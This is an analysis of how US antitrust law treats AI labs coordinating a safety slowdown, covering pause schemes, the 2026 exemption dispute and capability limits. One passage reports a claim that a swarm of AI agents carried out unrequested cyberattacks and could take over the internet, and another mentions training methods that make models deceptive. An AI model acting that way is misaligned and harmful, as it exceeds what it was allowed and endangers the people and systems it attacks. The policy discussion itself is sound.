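| Public computing or models | Adds a supplier | Some effect if large enough | Helps them as buyers | Little effect | Gives officials more power |
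| Cooperatives | Protects members | Strong for members | Helps only members | Some effect if members can object | Spreads control among members |
| Loyalty duty for agents | Helps sellers who pay no commission | Some effect | No direct help | No effect | Little effect |
| Disclosure of internal use | Little effect | No effect | Early warning of job losses | Reveals it without stopping it | Helps only if it covers political uses |
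| Governance duties and inspection | Little effect | Little effect | Some help if workers are represented | Strong if inspectors have access | Some effect, but officials gain power |
| Tax | No effect | No effect, or slightly higher prices | Strong if the money reaches them | Little effect | Some effect if it reduces owners' wealth |

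## Weighing competition against coordination on safety

Most antimonopoly rules are meant to make companies compete harder. Some leaders of frontier firms say they already compete too hard to make AI more capable quickly, and they want to slow down together. An agreement to do that might prevent a disaster, but it might also protect the leading firms and save them the cost of improving their products.

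No lab can afford to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two labs would each earn $8 billion if both slowed down and $5 billion if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would earn $2 billion and the other $10 billion. Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $5 billion instead of $8 billion.

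Two companies deciding whether to keep their prices high could face exactly the same numbers, and antitrust law deliberately bars them from agreeing to do so. But while a successful price cartel takes money from its customers, a successful safety agreement makes customers wait longer for better models and may protect millions of people who never bought one.

### How section 1 treats an agreement to slow down

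Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements between companies by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their effects, because such agreements are almost always harmful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se. A promise among labs to delay models or limit their abilities could count as an agreement to restrict output.

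In 1984 the Supreme Court made an exception for college sports, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. It applied the rule of reason to the colleges' limits on televised football but still found them illegal. AI labs would find it harder to claim the exception, since they already sell models without agreeing on how capable those models may be.

The rule of reason might not help the labs either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs could say that a safer model is a better product, and a court can consider that benefit to buyers. But if a model helped someone attack a power grid, most of the victims wouldn't be the lab's customers.

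Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 in four versions. If a lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the lab stops work on that model and other labs pause similar work. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards.

| Version | How it works | Risk under section 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, unless the labs secretly agreed | Rivals can carry on |
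| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract | High, possibly illegal per se | It binds only the labs that sign |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor that it will pause when the auditor says so | Uncertain | One lab's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | The labs obey a law | None for obeying | A government has to act |

In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Its charter goes further, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks that stopping alone would be lawful, but that assisting would probably require the other lab's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

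Labs that share an auditor may still face antitrust risk, although the arrangement looks safer because they never sign a contract with each other. If each lab signs with the auditor only because it expects the others to, a court may treat the separate contracts as one agreement. A judge did this in 2013 with the contracts Apple had signed with five book publishers.

### What labs can do without a new law

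Much safety work doesn't limit output. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead expects most such testing, and most sharing of incident reports, to survive a legal challenge. But the labs need to be careful about what else they reveal. One lab can warn another that a certain training method makes models deceptive, but if it adds that it will therefore delay its autumn launch until March, the other lab learns how long it will face less competitive pressure.

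A safety motive wouldn't excuse every agreement. Labs that agreed on a minimum price for their products to fund safety research would still be fixing prices, and two labs that agreed to split business customers and consumers between them to avoid duplicating work would be dividing a market.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research and standard-setting bodies some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government pay actual damages if they lose, instead of the usual triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict what participants sell, so a joint pause probably falls outside it. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

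Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention, and customers can still sue.

Until December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on the subject, the federal antitrust agencies said they would not challenge most collaborations between competitors whose combined market share was 20 percent or less. A collaboration among the leading frontier firms wouldn't have qualified anyway, because their combined share of model sales to businesses is far above that limit.

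Congress could create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Felstead supports this idea. The exemption would let labs warn each other quickly but wouldn't let them agree to stop development.

*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports antitrust experts' views on whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as prompt review letters. One said some industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, agencies could more easily use a review letter to approve careful information sharing than a slowdown.

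### The exemption dispute of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

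*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

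Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He acknowledged that some coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

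*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. An essay and three approving replies seem like weak evidence of an agreement, because rivals can share an opinion without promising each other anything. Private messages about launch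 dates would be much stronger evidence.

The companies asked the government for more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. They approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have an exemption.

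Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests can be consistent, since a company may want to coordinate while it waits for Congress to act. But it would need the exemption much less once Congress passed the regulation, so its willingness to let the exemption expire then would be a good test of its motives.

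On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the signers. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says that turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

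Those steps concern how each company supervises itself, so they carry much less antitrust risk than a limit on output. They also don't slow anyone down. If the signers later agreed to a joint pause, Trump's approval alone wouldn't protect them. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that federal officials' knowledge and tacit approval would not shield oil companies from liability for propping up gasoline prices.

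*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and argues for structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The distinction between talks and an exemption is useful. Under existing law, labs could reduce their antitrust risk by publishing an agenda, keeping records, inviting government observers, and banning discussion of prices, customers and launch dates. They could compare tests and warn each other about failures, but each would still have to decide alone whether to pause. That is a serious limitation if Amodei is right that competition stops them from pausing.

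### Agreed limits on capability

The limits on progress that Amodei wants could be agreed levels of capability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each level, and the labs would need a common way to measure capability. One possible measure is perplexity, which, like pretraining loss, shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words.

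Labs held back by a perplexity limit could turn to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. The limit could then restrict one kind of research while dangerous abilities kept growing.

A private agreement would bind only the labs that joined. If those labs stayed at a limit for a year while open-weight developers, seven months behind, kept going, the developers would reach the same limit with five months left. The labs would then be under heavy pressure to abandon the agreement. A slowdown that leaves followers free to continue would shrink the leaders' advantage, so "moat-digging" is a doubtful description of it.

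The leading labs could still gain in other ways from an agreement to delay training. If four labs each put off a $5 billion training run, they would together delay $20 billion of spending while their customers kept paying for the old models. They might have to cut prices as their models became more alike, but the agreement would have removed their most expensive form of competition. If newcomers also had to prove their safeguards to a committee of established labs, it would be fair to accuse the leaders of shutting out competitors.

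A court would first ask whether the labs had actually made an agreement. It would then look at who sets the limits, who decides whether a lab may exceed them, and whether a less restrictive arrangement would give the same protection. The agreement would be hardest to defend if rivals could veto each other's models. It would be easier to defend if an independent body applied published tests, though it might still be illegal per se. Labs would face less antitrust risk if they asked Congress to impose the limits, because the *Noerr* decision protects attempts to influence legislation.

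Sharing capability figures would make a safety agreement more reliable, because a common measure lets each lab check that the others are keeping their promises. It would also make a cartel more durable, since cheating by members often causes cartels to collapse. Without an agreement, sharing the figures might make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Felstead cites, models teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It finds that the danger can rise as teams are added, and also as teams learn more about each other's progress.

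### Racing and unchecked control

The simplest argument for having fewer labs is that each one can make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose every lab has a 2 percent chance of making one each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lab does so in a given year is about 6 percent with three labs and about 18 percent with ten. Competition could also raise each lab's risk, because a lab that fears losing customers has less time for testing.

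More competition also spreads dangerous abilities. A company that sells access to a model can block a customer who tries to design a weapon. It can't do that once anyone can download the model, and it can't recall the copies. The open-weight models that protect businesses from high prices could therefore make some attacks easier.

But having fewer labs is safer only if the remaining ones are careful. A monopolist whose own risk rose to 7 percent would be more dangerous than three labs at 2 percent each, whose combined risk is at most 6 percent. The monopolist would have more time and money for safety, but customers could not switch to a competitor if it neglected safety. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge its models. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 partly because each had the expertise.

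Competition can improve safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that this makes those companies more interested in the same practices. He also thinks the effect works best when the responsible company is in the lead. The effect is plausible when skilled researchers are scarce, but both claims serve Anthropic's interests as a leading company. Amodei still wants limits on speed, so he evidently doesn't think competition for staff is enough.

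A single lab, or a few labs acting as one, would also have the unchecked control over cognitive labor that worries 80,000 Hours. But 80,000 Hours accepts that efforts to limit concentration could backfire. For example, breaking up a careful leader might give a reckless rival the lead, and slowing every American lab might help an authoritarian government.

Many antitrust remedies avoid this conflict because they don't create another frontier lab. Letting rival assistants use Android's features, making it cheaper to switch cloud providers, or stopping a cloud company from seeing its competitor's weekly sales would do little to speed up the most dangerous research. Forcing a leader to share its strongest model, or paying new companies to match it, could speed that research up a great deal. An official who cares about both competition and safety can start with the remedies that don't create another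 lab.

### A public mandate open to all

A law requiring every frontier developer to pass the same safety tests would avoid the section 1 problem, because companies can obey a law without agreeing among themselves. It would also bind developers that refuse to join a private agreement. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier development as a whole.

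Whether such a law protected incumbents would depend on its details. A safety review that cost $50 million would take about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Legislators could reduce this burden by applying the law only to models above a capability threshold and by paying for the tests with public money. They should be more reluctant to exempt a small company whose model is as dangerous as a large company's.

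Under a safety-testing mandate, frontier firms could still lobby for tests that suited their own models, and an American law couldn't stop training in China. Officials would also gain power over a technology that governments may want for themselves, so the mandate would need published standards, a right of appeal and regular renewal by the legislature.

Trump promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026), so a federal limit on the pace of AI development looks unlikely while he is president. Labs that want a joint pause in the meantime could request a business review letter for a pause with a specific trigger, an independent judge and an end date. The Justice Department might refuse to answer or threaten to sue, but it would be reviewing a specific plan rather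 than a general request for immunity.
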